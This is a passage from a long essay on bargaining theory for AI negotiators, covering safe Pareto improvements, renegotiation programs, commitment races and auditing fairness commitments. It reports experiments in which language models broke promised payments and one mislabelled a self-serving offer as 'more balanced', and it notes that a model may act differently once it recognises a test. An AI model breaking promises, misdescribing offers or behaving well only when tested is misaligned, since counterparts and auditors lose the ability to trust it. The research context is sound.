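- The other side may join and then bargain harder, because conflict has become cheap.
- The other side may stay out and bargain harder against anyone who is willing to join.
- The two sides may insist on different SPIs, which is the selection problem again.

A party can protect itself from a participant that would bargain harder by agreeing to join only if the other side keeps its demands the same. That condition doesn't bind a counterpart that stays out, so the party also needs some reason to believe that outsiders won't treat it worse for being willing to join.

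### Programs that read each other

DiGiovanni and colleagues study these risks in program games, such as the one between the two scheduling assistants. Each party submits a program without seeing the other's, and each program then reads the other's code and returns an action. Submitting a program is therefore a conditional commitment. For example, a program from 1984 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only with an exact copy of itself.

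Each party may still guess wrongly about what program the other will submit. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore use a weak notion of equilibrium called subjective equilibrium, in which each party submits the program that is best given its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. The two assistants that never arranged a meeting were in such an equilibrium. To show that parties would join an SPI in this setting, we have to show that they would consider joining a good choice under a wide range of beliefs, including false ones.

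### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program is an ordinary bargaining program, called the default, with an additional routine around it. The routine has four steps:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do to each other.
3. If that result is wasteful, look up the replacement that each program proposes for it. A replacement may not leave either party worse off.
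4. If the two proposals match, carry them out. Otherwise, act as the defaults would have.

In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems negotiate over what values to give a successor. A's default program demands a 50 per cent share whatever happens. B's default program demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so if both systems run their defaults, the device is triggered.

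Now suppose both systems wrap their defaults in a renegotiation routine, and both propose the same replacement, in which each side attempts to take over without any doomsday device. The programs recognise each other, find that the defaults would end in doomsday and that their proposals match, and start the less destructive contest. If doomsday is worth −100 to each side and the contest 20, both gain 120. They still fight, and neither side has changed its original demand. A demands 50 per cent and B demands 80 per cent whether or not the other program renegotiates. If B's program demanded 95 per cent from counterparts that renegotiate, A could read this in the code and refuse to take part.

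### Why joining need not cost anything

Suppose A has chosen the program it considers best and is deciding whether to add a renegotiation routine. If B's program doesn't renegotiate, A's default runs as before. If B's program renegotiates but proposes a different replacement, both defaults run as before. If the proposals match, the result is at least as good for A as the default result. A therefore never loses by adding the routine, and may gain.

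This argument holds only if B's program treats A's new program as it would have treated the old one whenever A's and B's programs don't renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this being certain that renegotiation won't be punished. They find it plausible because, in those cases, A's program behaves towards B as it did before, so B has nothing to react to. They also assume that a party that expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

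The argument works for any replacement A might propose, so it gives A and B no reason to propose the same one. In the dispute over territory, A might accept only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, while B might accept only an even lottery. If A is the stronger side, the proposals don't match and the war goes ahead.

### Offering a set of fallbacks

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program list many acceptable replacements. If the lists overlap, the programs pick from the shared outcomes, choosing one where no other shared outcome would be better for both sides. Otherwise, the defaults stand.

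In the meeting example, the first principal values slot 1 at 3, the second values slot 2 at 3, and each values any other slot at 1. Suppose the first principal's program lists every outcome that gives the second principal at most 1, and the second's program lists every outcome that gives the first at most 1. The best outcome that appears on both lists is slot 3, so the principals meet then. If the second program also lists slot 1, the first principal gets its favourite slot. The long list therefore protects the first principal against a tough counterpart without reducing its payoff against a more accommodating one.

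But a fixed list can backfire. Suppose the programs would have agreed on a lottery that gives slot 1 with probability two thirds and otherwise no meeting, worth 2 to the first principal and two thirds to the second. If both lists also contain slot 3, the programs may pick that instead, since neither option is better for both sides, and the first principal's payoff drops from 2 to 1. The list therefore has to depend on the other program. A principal's program first works out what would happen without any additions to its list, then adds only outcomes that leave its principal at least as well off.

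DiGiovanni and colleagues cap what the additional offers may give the other side at the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), a notion they take from the economist Matthew Rabin. The PMM consists of each party's payoff under the efficient agreement that party likes least. In the meeting example, the first principal's least favourite efficient agreement is slot 2 and the second's is slot 1. Each is worth 1 to the party that dislikes it, so the PMM is (1, 1), the same payoffs that slot 3 provides.

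In the dispute over territory, the efficient agreements range from A taking everything to B taking everything, so the PMM is (0, 0). When war would otherwise break out, A's program adds every outcome in which B gets exactly 0 and A gets anything from 0 to 100, and B's program adds every outcome in which A gets exactly 0 and B gets anything from 0 to 100. The additions overlap at one point, (0, 0), even though each side has favoured itself as far as it can and neither had to guess which fallback the other would prefer. Both sides could reach (0, 0) by leaving the territory empty, for example.

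If A made a more generous offer, the problem with the even draw would return. If A's program also listed outcomes worth 50 to B, B would have a reason to remove every outcome worth less than 50 to itself from its own list, including some that A was hoping for. An offer worth 0 to B is no better for B than conceding the whole territory, so B has no reason to refuse to concede in order to get it.

The two programs also need the same rule for picking an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the parties need not fight over which rule to use. The parties can achieve anything under B's preferred rule that A could have achieved under its own, by shortening their lists to the single outcome that A's rule would have picked. If they expect each other to bargain equally hard under either rule, they should be indifferent between the two. They still have to agree on one, just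 as they have to agree on a programming language.

### What the guarantee is worth

The central theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues applies to any subjective equilibrium in which some party gets less than its PMM payoff. Each party could then add the fallbacks just described to its program without expecting, by its own beliefs, to do worse. If all of them do so, each gets at least its PMM payoff, so none ends up worse off than under the efficient agreement it likes least. The theorem holds for any number of parties.

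The theorem doesn't show that parties must offer these fallbacks. A party that is sure its counterpart will never list a matching outcome expects to do equally well whether or not it offers a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that such a party will offer one anyway. This seems reasonable if the offer has no downside, but even a small one, such as the effort of making the offer verifiable, could reverse the choice.

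The size of the benefit varies a great deal between disputes:

| Dispute | Payoffs if talks fail | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging a meeting | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Territory worth 100, with a costly war | −50, −50 | 0, 0 |
| 100 units to divide, nothing without a deal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The clash between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky norms | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |

When two parties divide 100 units and get nothing without a deal, the guarantee adds nothing, because failure is no worse than complete surrender. In the clash between fairness norms, A is guaranteed 5 because every efficient agreement gives it at least that much, while B is guaranteed nothing. The guarantee matters most when conflict is far worse than giving in. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of mutually assured destruction, where both sides avoid annihilation if they would each rather yield to any demand than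 be annihilated. That is a large benefit, but the guarantee only sets a minimum. In the dispute over territory, two parties that end at (0, 0) avoid a war but get none of the value they were fighting over.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that further rounds of renegotiation need not lift the parties well above this floor, even if every round has to leave both sides better off. Suppose A expects B's offers to rise over ten rounds until the last one gives A 99 of the 100 units. A's best plan is then to concede as little as possible, perhaps a tenth of a unit per round, and wait. If B expects the same of A, they finish with about 1 unit each.

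### Committing at the same time

The theorem assumes that neither party's choice of program influences the other's. The programs respond to each other, but B must choose its program before learning which one A chose. If A announces its program first, B can study the fallbacks it offers and design its demands around them. In a negotiation with private information, a party that moves first and offers to renegotiate might also reveal that it fears a conflict.

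The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that each agent must either believe its own commitment is almost no evidence about what the others will commit to, or ignore that evidence. Two negotiators built on the same model may well reason alike, in which case A's decision to raise its demand is evidence that B is raising its own. DiGiovanni would also like to cover systems that can respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself. He reports unpublished work in which the core argument did not seem to depend on simultaneous choice, but he has not yet checked this precisely.

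### Beliefs about those who stay out

In its 2024 summary, the Center on Long-Term Risk called the theorem's assumptions about beliefs "mild". In July 2026, it changed this to "arguably strong". The doubtful assumption is that nobody will bargain harder against a party because it is willing to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni defends the claim roughly as follows. Suppose A offers B a fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against parties that use SPIs. The fallback was B's reason to bargain harder, but B loses it by doing so. So A shouldn't expect B to bargain harder.

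This assumes that B reacts to the details of A's program. B might instead react to a crude label, such as whether A uses SPIs at all. It could have a reason to, because a party that responds to everything it learns about its counterpart is easier to exploit. Suppose B stays out of all SPIs, assumes that anyone who uses them must fear conflict, and takes an extra 30 units from every such party. Suppose too that joining saves A 60 units in one encounter out of ten, or 6 units on average. Joining then benefits A only if fewer than one in five of its counterparts behave like B. Nobody knows how common such counterparts would be, and a developer would need a rough estimate before making its negotiator's willingness to use SPIs public.

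### A flaw in the fallback offer

The program that produces the guarantee, Algorithm 2 in the paper, also has a problem, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing. The program currently extends the PMM fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of renegotiation, no matter how stubbornly that counterpart renegotiates, which makes stubbornness safer.

Suppose A and B are heading for war over the territory and their programs compare lists. B could list a division that gives it 60 and A 40, which A is certain to accept, or hold out for 90, which A will accept with probability q. Without the PMM fallback, a refusal means war, so holding out is worth 90q − 50(1 − q) to B, which exceeds 60 only if q is above about 79 per cent. With the fallback, a refusal leaves B with 0, so holding out is worth 90q, which exceeds 60 if q is above about 67 per cent. If B puts q at 75 per cent,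 A's offer of the fallback causes B to hold out, and A gets at most 10 instead of 40.

The proof is still valid, since it assumes that counterparts don't shorten their lists in response to the fallback. But in the example, B has a good reason to shorten its list, so the assumption is hard to justify for the program as written.

The proposed repair is for A to offer the fallback only if B lists everything it would have listed without the offer. If B shortened its list, it would face war again, and holding out would again require odds of 79 per cent. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but says he still has to confirm that it makes sense formally. Each program would have to work out what the other would have done in different circumstances, while the other does the same.

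### Knowing what the other side would have done

Much of the theory relies on a party being able to see how the other would have responded to a different program. In a program game, A can do this by reading B's code. If A can't check, it can't tell whether B would have demanded 80 per cent anyway or raised its demand to that level after seeing that A was willing to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni leaves open whether a surrogate goal could make this check unnecessary. A developer could give its AI system the surrogate goal and then leave all the bargaining to it. Counterparts would only have to verify that the developer had changed the system's goal. They wouldn't need to know how it would have bargained otherwise, since a system that really has the surrogate goal has no reason to take surrogate threats lightly.

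### Demands that rise because conflict is cheaper

A renegotiation program leaves its default program's demands alone, but somebody has to write the default. If that person expects the SPI to soften any conflict, they may write a bolder one. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take less care. A wary counterpart will want some assurance against it, and DiGiovanni describes two possible conditions:

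- Participation independence means that a party's demands are the same as they would have been if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence means that a party's demands are the same as they would have been if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

A party can satisfy participation independence and still fail the foreknowledge test. In DiGiovanni's example, a party demands 60 per cent of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known the counterpart would not take part.

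For example, suppose B always accepts a demand for 50, but accepts a demand for 60 only nine times in ten and otherwise fights, in which case A loses 100. Demanding 60 is then worth 44 to A (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100), so A would demand 50. But if B takes part in an SPI under which A loses nothing in a fight, demanding 60 is worth 54. A therefore does best to demand 60 if it thinks the chance that B will take part is above 60 per cent.

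Once A has fixed its demand at 60, B loses nothing by joining, because A will ask for 60 either way. That is why participation independence is enough for B to prefer joining in the setting of DiGiovanni and colleagues, where the parties choose their programs independently and the condition holds automatically. But B is worse off than if SPIs didn't exist, because A would then have asked for 50. If B stays out, one encounter in ten ends in a real fight that A would otherwise have avoided.

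Foreknowledge independence would prevent both of these results. Some researchers consider it important, though DiGiovanni admits that the exact argument for requiring it is less clear. It appeals to a developer acting alone because the negotiator treats counterparts that never adopt an SPI as it would have anyway, so the SPI can't backfire against them. But it is harder to achieve, because it restricts how the developer may use its own expectations. DiGiovanni calls both definitions provisional.

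### Kovařík's objection

The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík has argued that parties will rarely keep their demands fixed once SPIs are common. He says an SPI works fully as intended only if everyone acts as if nobody had ever thought of it. He imagines principals who have already sent out their representatives and can no longer influence them. A fairy whose existence no one had suspected then offers a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with better ones. Those principals should sign, but real principals know about the offer in advance and can change their demands in response.

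His example is a merchant whose caravans meet bandits. The merchant commits each caravan to treat a toy gun exactly like a real one, so that bandits can carry toys and nobody gets shot. The cargo is worth 10 and food costs each side 1. A robbery with real guns ruins 2 units of cargo, and the two sides split the rest. The merchant's payoffs are:

| | Bandits carry real guns | Bandits carry toy guns |
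|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3 | 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2 | 9 |

When all bandits carry real guns, the merchant should tell its caravans to give in. Once more than half of them carry toys, the merchant earns more by telling the caravans to resist everyone. The caravans still treat both kinds of gun alike, so the merchant has kept its word, but the bandits with toys get nothing. This can happen without anyone planning it, because if merchants who happen to employ stubborn guards make more money, such guards will become more common.

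The outcome depends on the setting. The bandits may give up robbery, which seems good, but Kovařík points out that the same process could drive away someone who wanted to build a bridge for the merchants to use. Bandits who can commit first, and whom the merchant sees commit, will insist on real guns because this makes the caravan give in. If each side believes it committed first, caravans with orders to resist will meet bandits with real guns.

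Oesterheld replied that he and others who work on SPIs already knew that demands have to stay fixed, and that it is often realistic to assume they will. For example, an agent that changes its own goals on the spot makes all its later decisions by the new goals. Or two people in a dispute could each send a lawyer whose contract pays according to the payoffs of the modified game. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by listening. Oesterheld conceded that a client could instead hire a more aggressive lawyer, though he doubted that clients can easily tell which lawyers are aggressive.

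Another reader thought the merchant had made the wrong commitment. It should instead promise to work out how its caravans would respond if all bandits carried real guns, and to follow that policy whatever the bandits carry. Bandits should bring toy guns only to merchants who have made this stronger promise. A merchant known for keeping it would then do better than competitors who faced real guns.

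Kovařík agreed that the stronger promise would solve the problem, but he could not see how people would make it. A world without toy guns might have a quite different history, and it may be unclear what the same merchant would have done there. The bandits would also have to detect any difference between the merchant's present policy and that hypothetical one. He found such promises more realistic for very advanced AI systems. DiGiovanni refers to Kovařík's objection when he introduces foreknowledge independence, which requires something close to the stronger promise. For present-day principals, Kovařík suggested partial remedies, such as agents that cannot change their policy for a fixed period, or payments to a party that the arrangement would otherwise leave worse off.

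## Incentives to defect, and what makes a fairness commitment credible

In Kovařík's example, a merchant keeps its promise about toy guns and still profits at the bandits' expense. A developer that commits its AI negotiator to fair bargaining will have similar opportunities to profit at its counterparts' expense without breaking its promise. Counterparts know this, so they may doubt the commitment even when the developer means it.

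### Three policies for dividing 100 units

Suppose A and B each choose one of three policies for their negotiators. A negotiator can insist on 50 units and refuse anything less, demand 80 and refuse anything less, or accommodate, which means taking whatever the other side leaves. Two accommodating negotiators split the 100 units evenly, and incompatible demands leave both principals with nothing. A's payoff comes first:

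| | B insists on 50 | B demands 80 | B accommodates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A insists on 50** | 50, 50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| **A demands 80** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| **A accommodates** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

A gets 80 instead of 50 by demanding 80 from an accommodating negotiator, but gets nothing if the negotiator insists on 50.

Insisting on 50 has no advantage for A once B's policy is fixed. If B insists on 50 or accommodates, A gets 50 units whether it insists or accommodates. If B demands 80, A gets 20 units by accommodating and none by insisting. A therefore gains from insisting only if doing so changes B's choice. B demands 80 if it knows that A will accommodate, but settles for 50 if it knows that A will insist. A commitment to insist is thus worth 30 units to A if B sees and believes it in time. If B misses it, the commitment can't help A, and it leaves A with nothing if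 B demands 80.

A's commitment to an even split can deter B even if B isn't certain A will keep it. If B thinks A insists on 50 with probability i and otherwise accommodates, demanding 80 is worth 80(1 − i) to B and settling for half is worth 50. Demanding 80 is therefore worse for B once i is above three eighths. For a demand of x, the threshold is 1 − 50/x, which is also how often Yudkowsky's rule would have A refuse. For a given probability of refusal, it makes no difference to B whether A refuses at random or B is unsure which kind of negotiator it faces. If B would lose another 100 units in a clash, beyond the lost deal, the threshold for a demand of 80 falls to one sixth, so a commitment that B doubts may still deter it when conflict is very damaging.

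But if A has bound its negotiator and B thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it has, B demands 80 and both get nothing. This could not happen in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, because both players saw every commitment on their screens and nobody could revoke one. A developer has to make its commitment visible and irrevocable itself.

### Publishing one policy and deploying another

The most obvious way to cheat is to publish a promise to ask for 50 and deploy a negotiator that demands 80. The developer gains 30 units if its counterpart has stopped guarding against high demands. If the parties are dividing a single sum, the counterpart notices as soon as it hears the demand, and can still refuse. The deception is harder to detect when the parties bargain over many issues at once, since the counterpart may not know what a package is worth to the other side.

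A developer can also make its negotiator tougher without contradicting a loosely worded promise to be fair. For example, a firm can tell its agent to bargain as if the firm were more patient than it is. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between language models over the quantity and price of a product. Delay reduced the value of a deal, and the prompts stated how patient each side was. These stated levels of patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the experimental design could explain in how the surplus was divided. Both agents knew both levels, so the experiment did not test secret instructions. But in a real negotiation, a counterpart can't easily check whether a stated level of patience is true.

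Under the payoffs in the table, the developer also has a reason for the opposite deception. If B will believe that A insists on 50, A does best to publish that policy but deploy a negotiator that accommodates. A then gets 50 from everyone who believes the policy and 20 from anyone who demands 80 regardless. B can work this out, so it has reason to suspect that a negotiator is softer than its principal claims.

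Economists have studied the same problem with human agents. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that, under two conditions, a contract between a principal and an agent can't commit the principal if outsiders can't see it. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the usual problems between principals and agents, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. The game then has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as it would without agents. A hidden contract can't influence the other side's choice, so the principal writes whatever contract is best given that choice, and the agent does what the principal would have done in person.

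Katz also found that these conditions usually fail. When they do, terms meant only to motivate an agent or share risk may also commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a company might limit the length of its negotiator's conversations to save computing costs, which would make it more believable that the negotiator will walk away.

Commitment is much more powerful when everyone can see the contracts. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that every Pareto optimal outcome of a game can then become the only equilibrium in which nobody relies on empty threats. These outcomes include both even and very lopsided splits, so visible policies make fair commitments possible without favouring them over unfair ones. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which players could send delegates to an ultimatum game. When the other side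 could see the delegate's incentives, the player who sent the delegate benefited, whether making or receiving the offer.

Hidden contracts may still have some effect if the other side can see that a principal has hired an agent. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, illustrate this with a game in which player 1 makes a low or a high offer. If player 2 accepts, the low offer gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, and the high offer gives player 1 $1 and player 2 $5. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. If the players bargained in person, player 2 would accept the low offer, so player 1 would make it.

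Player 2 can instead pay a fee to hire an agent. A tough contract rewards the agent only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and a weak contract rewards it for accepting anything. Player 1 sees the agent but not the contract, and does best to make the low offer if the chance of a weak contract is above one fifth. But player 2 would have no reason to pay someone to accept a low offer that she could accept herself. If player 1 reasons this way, player 1 will conclude from seeing an agent that the contract is tough, and will make the high offer.

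Koçkesen and Ok prove that a version of this argument works in a wide class of games with successive moves, provided that hiring is cheap enough and nobody can renegotiate the contract once play begins. The argument applies poorly to AI negotiators, because companies also use them for their speed and low cost, so a counterpart that meets one can't infer that its principal wanted a tough bargainer. An expensive outside audit would be a better signal, since a developer has less reason to pay for one if it intends to give in.

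### What a counterpart would have to check

B can rely on A's published policy if B knows that the deployed system is the one A described, that this system follows the policy, and that A won't replace or overrule it. The first condition is the easiest to check, because an auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the software it tested with one of the software in use.

Checking behaviour takes more work. If an auditor makes 59 unfair offers and the negotiator refuses all of them, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it accepts fewer than one such offer in twenty. A policy of refusing at random is harder to verify. Under Yudkowsky's rule, A should accept a demand for 60 just under 83 per cent of the time. If A instead accepts it 90 per cent of the time, B gains by making the demand. An auditor needs about 200 test offers to tell these rates apart with a small chance of error. Even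 then, the auditor learns only about the kinds of offer it tried, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

Ordinary software that blocks any deal worth less than 50 is easier to audit, because an auditor can read the rule in its code. But it needs data on what each deal is worth to A, which A may not want B to see. A seller that reveals the lowest price it would accept invites an offer at that price.

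In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how language models use information of this kind. They instructed ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, to maximise their own gains. In the bargaining experiment, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value negotiated a price. There were 15 pairs of costs and values, either side could start, and the agents had two, four or six messages in total. Each agent knew its own figure and was told either nothing about the other side, only whether a profitable deal existed, or the other side's exact figure.

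The researchers scored how evenly a deal divided the gains, from 0 if one side got everything to 1 for an even split. When agents learned the exact figures instead of only whether a profitable deal existed, some models reached more deals but much less balanced ones:

| Model | Messages | Agreement rate | Average balance of the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 70% → 93.3% | 0.84 → 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | 80% → 100% | 0.89 → 0.17 |

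For comparison, a deal that divides the gains 96 to 4 scores about 0.15. With six messages, and counting failed negotiations as zero, exact figures improved the overall score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7. Longer conversations also helped several models. When Claude Opus 5.5 had exact figures, its deals averaged 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six.

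When a negotiation is limited to two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses it. GPT-5.1 sellers that knew the exact figures took 97.3 per cent of the gains in their deals when they named the price, but only 0.4 per cent when the buyer named it. The agents that accepted these prices behaved like the accommodating negotiator in the table. A developer that deploys such a model without a refusal rule may have adopted an accommodating policy without realising it, even if its published policy is different.

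Exact information caused a different problem in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. Compared with agents that knew only how the others ranked, fully informed sellers of every model set higher markups over their costs, and fully informed buyers of nine models offered less. For Claude Opus 5.5, the gains that buyers and sellers realised fell from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent of the maximum. The auction's matches could have produced over 99 per cent, but in many pairs the buyer offered less than the seller asked. All six combinations of two different models tested also did worse on average with exact information.

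The researchers simply told these agents the facts about payoffs, so the experiments don't show how agents respond to a commitment they have to verify. The reported uncertainty also reflects differences between markets, not how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Still, the results suggest that an auditor should confirm a negotiator's rule without revealing its principal's limits. Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that proposed trades to maximise the total gain, which both agents then had to accept. With exact information, this arrangement produced nearly optimal results, although agents bargaining directly in the same markets did better with less of it.

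### Choosing the norm that favours one's own side

A developer can also gain an advantage openly, by committing to a fairness norm because it favours its own side, as when A insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Counterparts willing to accept more than one norm lose out.

B can't tell from one negotiation whether A's developer believes in the norm it chose. An auditor can learn more by running the negotiator on both sides of the same dispute. If the negotiator defends one norm as a buyer and another as a seller, the developer probably chose each for advantage. This test won't catch a company that only buys and has sincerely adopted a norm that happens to favour buyers. The main deterrent for such a company is the risk of meeting a seller that insists on a different norm.

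Choosing a model can have the same effect as choosing a norm. Liang and Xu gave all the models in their negotiations a common prompt, but when both sides used models from the same company, buyers kept an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. When the leading models of different companies negotiated with each other, Gemini captured 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller, while Qwen kept 27 per cent as a seller. A company could pick a model for how it bargains and truthfully say that it never told the model to be unfair. The next version may bargain differently, so an audit would have to test the version in use.

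Negotiators may also use the language of fairness to win a larger share. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' trading experiments, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it would have raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even deal. An agent needs to know something about both sides' payoffs to catch a false claim like this, but that knowledge can also help it press for a larger share.

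### Binding first to a high demand

A party that binds its negotiator to demand 80 wants the other side to know. The main deterrent to doing this is an earlier commitment to 50 by the other side. As in any commitment race, each side may bind itself without knowing what the other has done, or expecting the other's commitment to fail.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, when each attempt to commit has a probability q of succeeding that is below one, the only outcome that survives the removal of inferior strategies is one in which conflict occurs with probability q². To see why, suppose that a party which alone succeeds in binding itself takes all 100 units, and that the parties split them evenly if both attempts fail. Each attempt succeeds half the time. A's average payoffs are then:

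| | B attempts to commit | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A attempts to commit** | 37.5 | 75 |
| **A does not** | 25 | 50 |

A and B each gain by attempting a commitment, whatever the other does. When both try, they average 37.5 each instead of 50, because both attempts succeed a quarter of the time and the parties then get nothing. More reliable commitments make this worse. If each attempt succeeds nine times in ten, conflict occurs 81 per cent of the time. If commitments never fail, A gains nothing by matching an attempt that is certain to succeed, so one side may give way in that version of the model.

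According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the result depends on the parties being able to attempt commitments only before they negotiate. A principal that fixes its negotiator's policy in advance is in that position. The key finding of Miettinen's (2022) survey of this literature, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, is that costly commitments that may fail can make inefficiency unavoidable.

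Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, reached a related conclusion earlier with a model in which each party can back out at a cost that only it knows. According to the summary in Dutta (2011), *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement if high costs are unlikely. Although most parties could then back out at low cost, a party that expects its counterpart to be able to do so has more reason to make a tough demand. Occasionally, backing out is too costly for both parties, and they fail to agree.

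Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and B has bound itself to demand 80 but can back out for a penalty of 30. If A also holds out for 80, B can get at most 20 by backing out, which is less than the penalty, so there is no deal. If A holds out for 50, B can back out, take 50 and keep 20 after the penalty. A therefore does better by committing to 50 than to 80, because a fair demand makes it easier for an overcommitted counterpart to give way.

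Time limits on commitments can also help. In the model in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random. The negotiators begin with incompatible offers and wait until one side's commitment lapses, so they lose time but eventually agree. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. A developer worried about mistaken demands could give those demands an expiry date, though a counterpart that learned the date could wait for it.

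The risk of impasse may not discourage people as much as it should. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which players receiving offers committed to a minimum share. Knowing whether the other player had also committed did not affect their commitments. AI negotiators might respond better to such information, but their developers may set the commitments before it is available. In that case, the developer's expectations matter more than the negotiator's skill, as they do with the bolder demands that an SPI can encourage.

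### Giving way when the commitment becomes expensive

If A has committed to refusing less than 50 and B demands 80 anyway, keeping the commitment leaves A with nothing, while overruling its negotiator would get A 20. B would gain 80 if A did this, so B has good reason to encourage it rather than complain. It would hurt A's future negotiators and other principals with similar commitments, because their promises would become less believable.

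Reputation may be enough to stop A from giving way if it bargains often. Overruling its negotiator gains A 20 units now, but later counterparts that hear about it will demand 80, and A will lose 30 units each time. Holding firm is therefore worthwhile if even one later counterpart is sure to find out. If each has only a one in ten chance of finding out, holding firm is worthwhile only if A has at least seven later negotiations. A busy commercial negotiator easily meets this condition, unless its deals are confidential.

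Where reputation is too weak, A could copy Schelling's house buyer by agreeing to forfeit a deposit held by a third party if its negotiator accepts less than 50. The deposit must be at least 50 units to make every offer below 50 unprofitable for A. If it is only 25, B can offer 30, and A will accept because it still keeps 5 after losing the deposit. In Chen and colleagues' study, players could choose both a minimum share and a penalty for backing down. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the commitment credible, but players often set it too low.

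The third party might also agree to return the deposit. A commitment can keep its value even if it can be amended, as long as the other side sees the final version before bargaining starts. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* shows this for two firms whose managers choose how much to produce. The managers' contracts keep their strategic value even if the owners can renegotiate them before they become common knowledge, although many more outcomes then become possible. An amendment during a negotiation is more damaging, because A would make it just when the commitment was supposed to hold.

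### Promises and contracts between language models

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep their promises once doing so puts them at a disadvantage. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. Apart from two green chips for the start and goal squares, one player has only red chips and the other only blue. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but gets nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

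The players could promise to spend chips on some of each other's later steps, but nothing forced them to keep those promises. A player that had secured its own route could therefore gain 5 points by keeping a chip it had promised to spend on its partner. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. On average, they failed to make 32 per cent of promised payments when they came due. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. Some players may have failed to pay because they had run out of chips.

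Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, software automatically paid for the squares the players had listed. In another, a separate model read the players' conversation at every turn and decided whether it covered the move. A third version transferred points when a player reached the goal.

| Contract | Points earned, as a share of the maximum | Both players reached the goal | Promises outside the contract broken |
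|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Automatic payment for listed squares | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Agreement in ordinary language | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Transfer of points | 78% | 62% | 30% |

Automatic payment helped most, but it did not make the models much more likely to keep their other promises. They made 38 per cent fewer of these promises because they no longer needed them. When players could swap chips immediately, so that neither had to trust the other, automatic payment raised the share of points only from 81 to 84 per cent. This suggests that the contract helped in the original game mainly by making later payments dependable.

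Agreements in ordinary language did badly even though the judging model was seldom at fault. Of the 1,155 moves it approved, only three were approved by mistake. The players often needed trades beyond those they had agreed, but proposed fewer of them. When they declined a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under automatic payment. A negotiator with a loosely worded fairness agreement might similarly assume that it settles more than it does.

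A stake in the other player's success also made promises slightly more reliable. On some boards, one player controlled the squares next to the goal and could finish without its partner's help, then break its promise. Players in this position broke about 30 per cent of their promises at those squares when there was no contract, and 21 per cent when the contract could transfer points for reaching the goal.

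On boards where one player could finish alone and the other couldn't, automatic payment raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Only 6 per cent of these boards left both players better off than they could have been without any dealings. A party in a strong position may therefore have little reason to sign. It may also exploit what it knows about the other side's weakness. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the stronger player gained a net 12.9 points from the transfer contract when the players could see each other's positions, and 5.1 when they couldn't.

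These were small or older models playing copies of themselves, usually once per board, with no later games in which a reputation could matter. The contracts also had perfect enforcement. A player that no longer had a chip it owed under a contract lost all its points. States have no such enforcer, and companies in different countries may have only a slow and uncertain one.

### Whether developers can bind themselves

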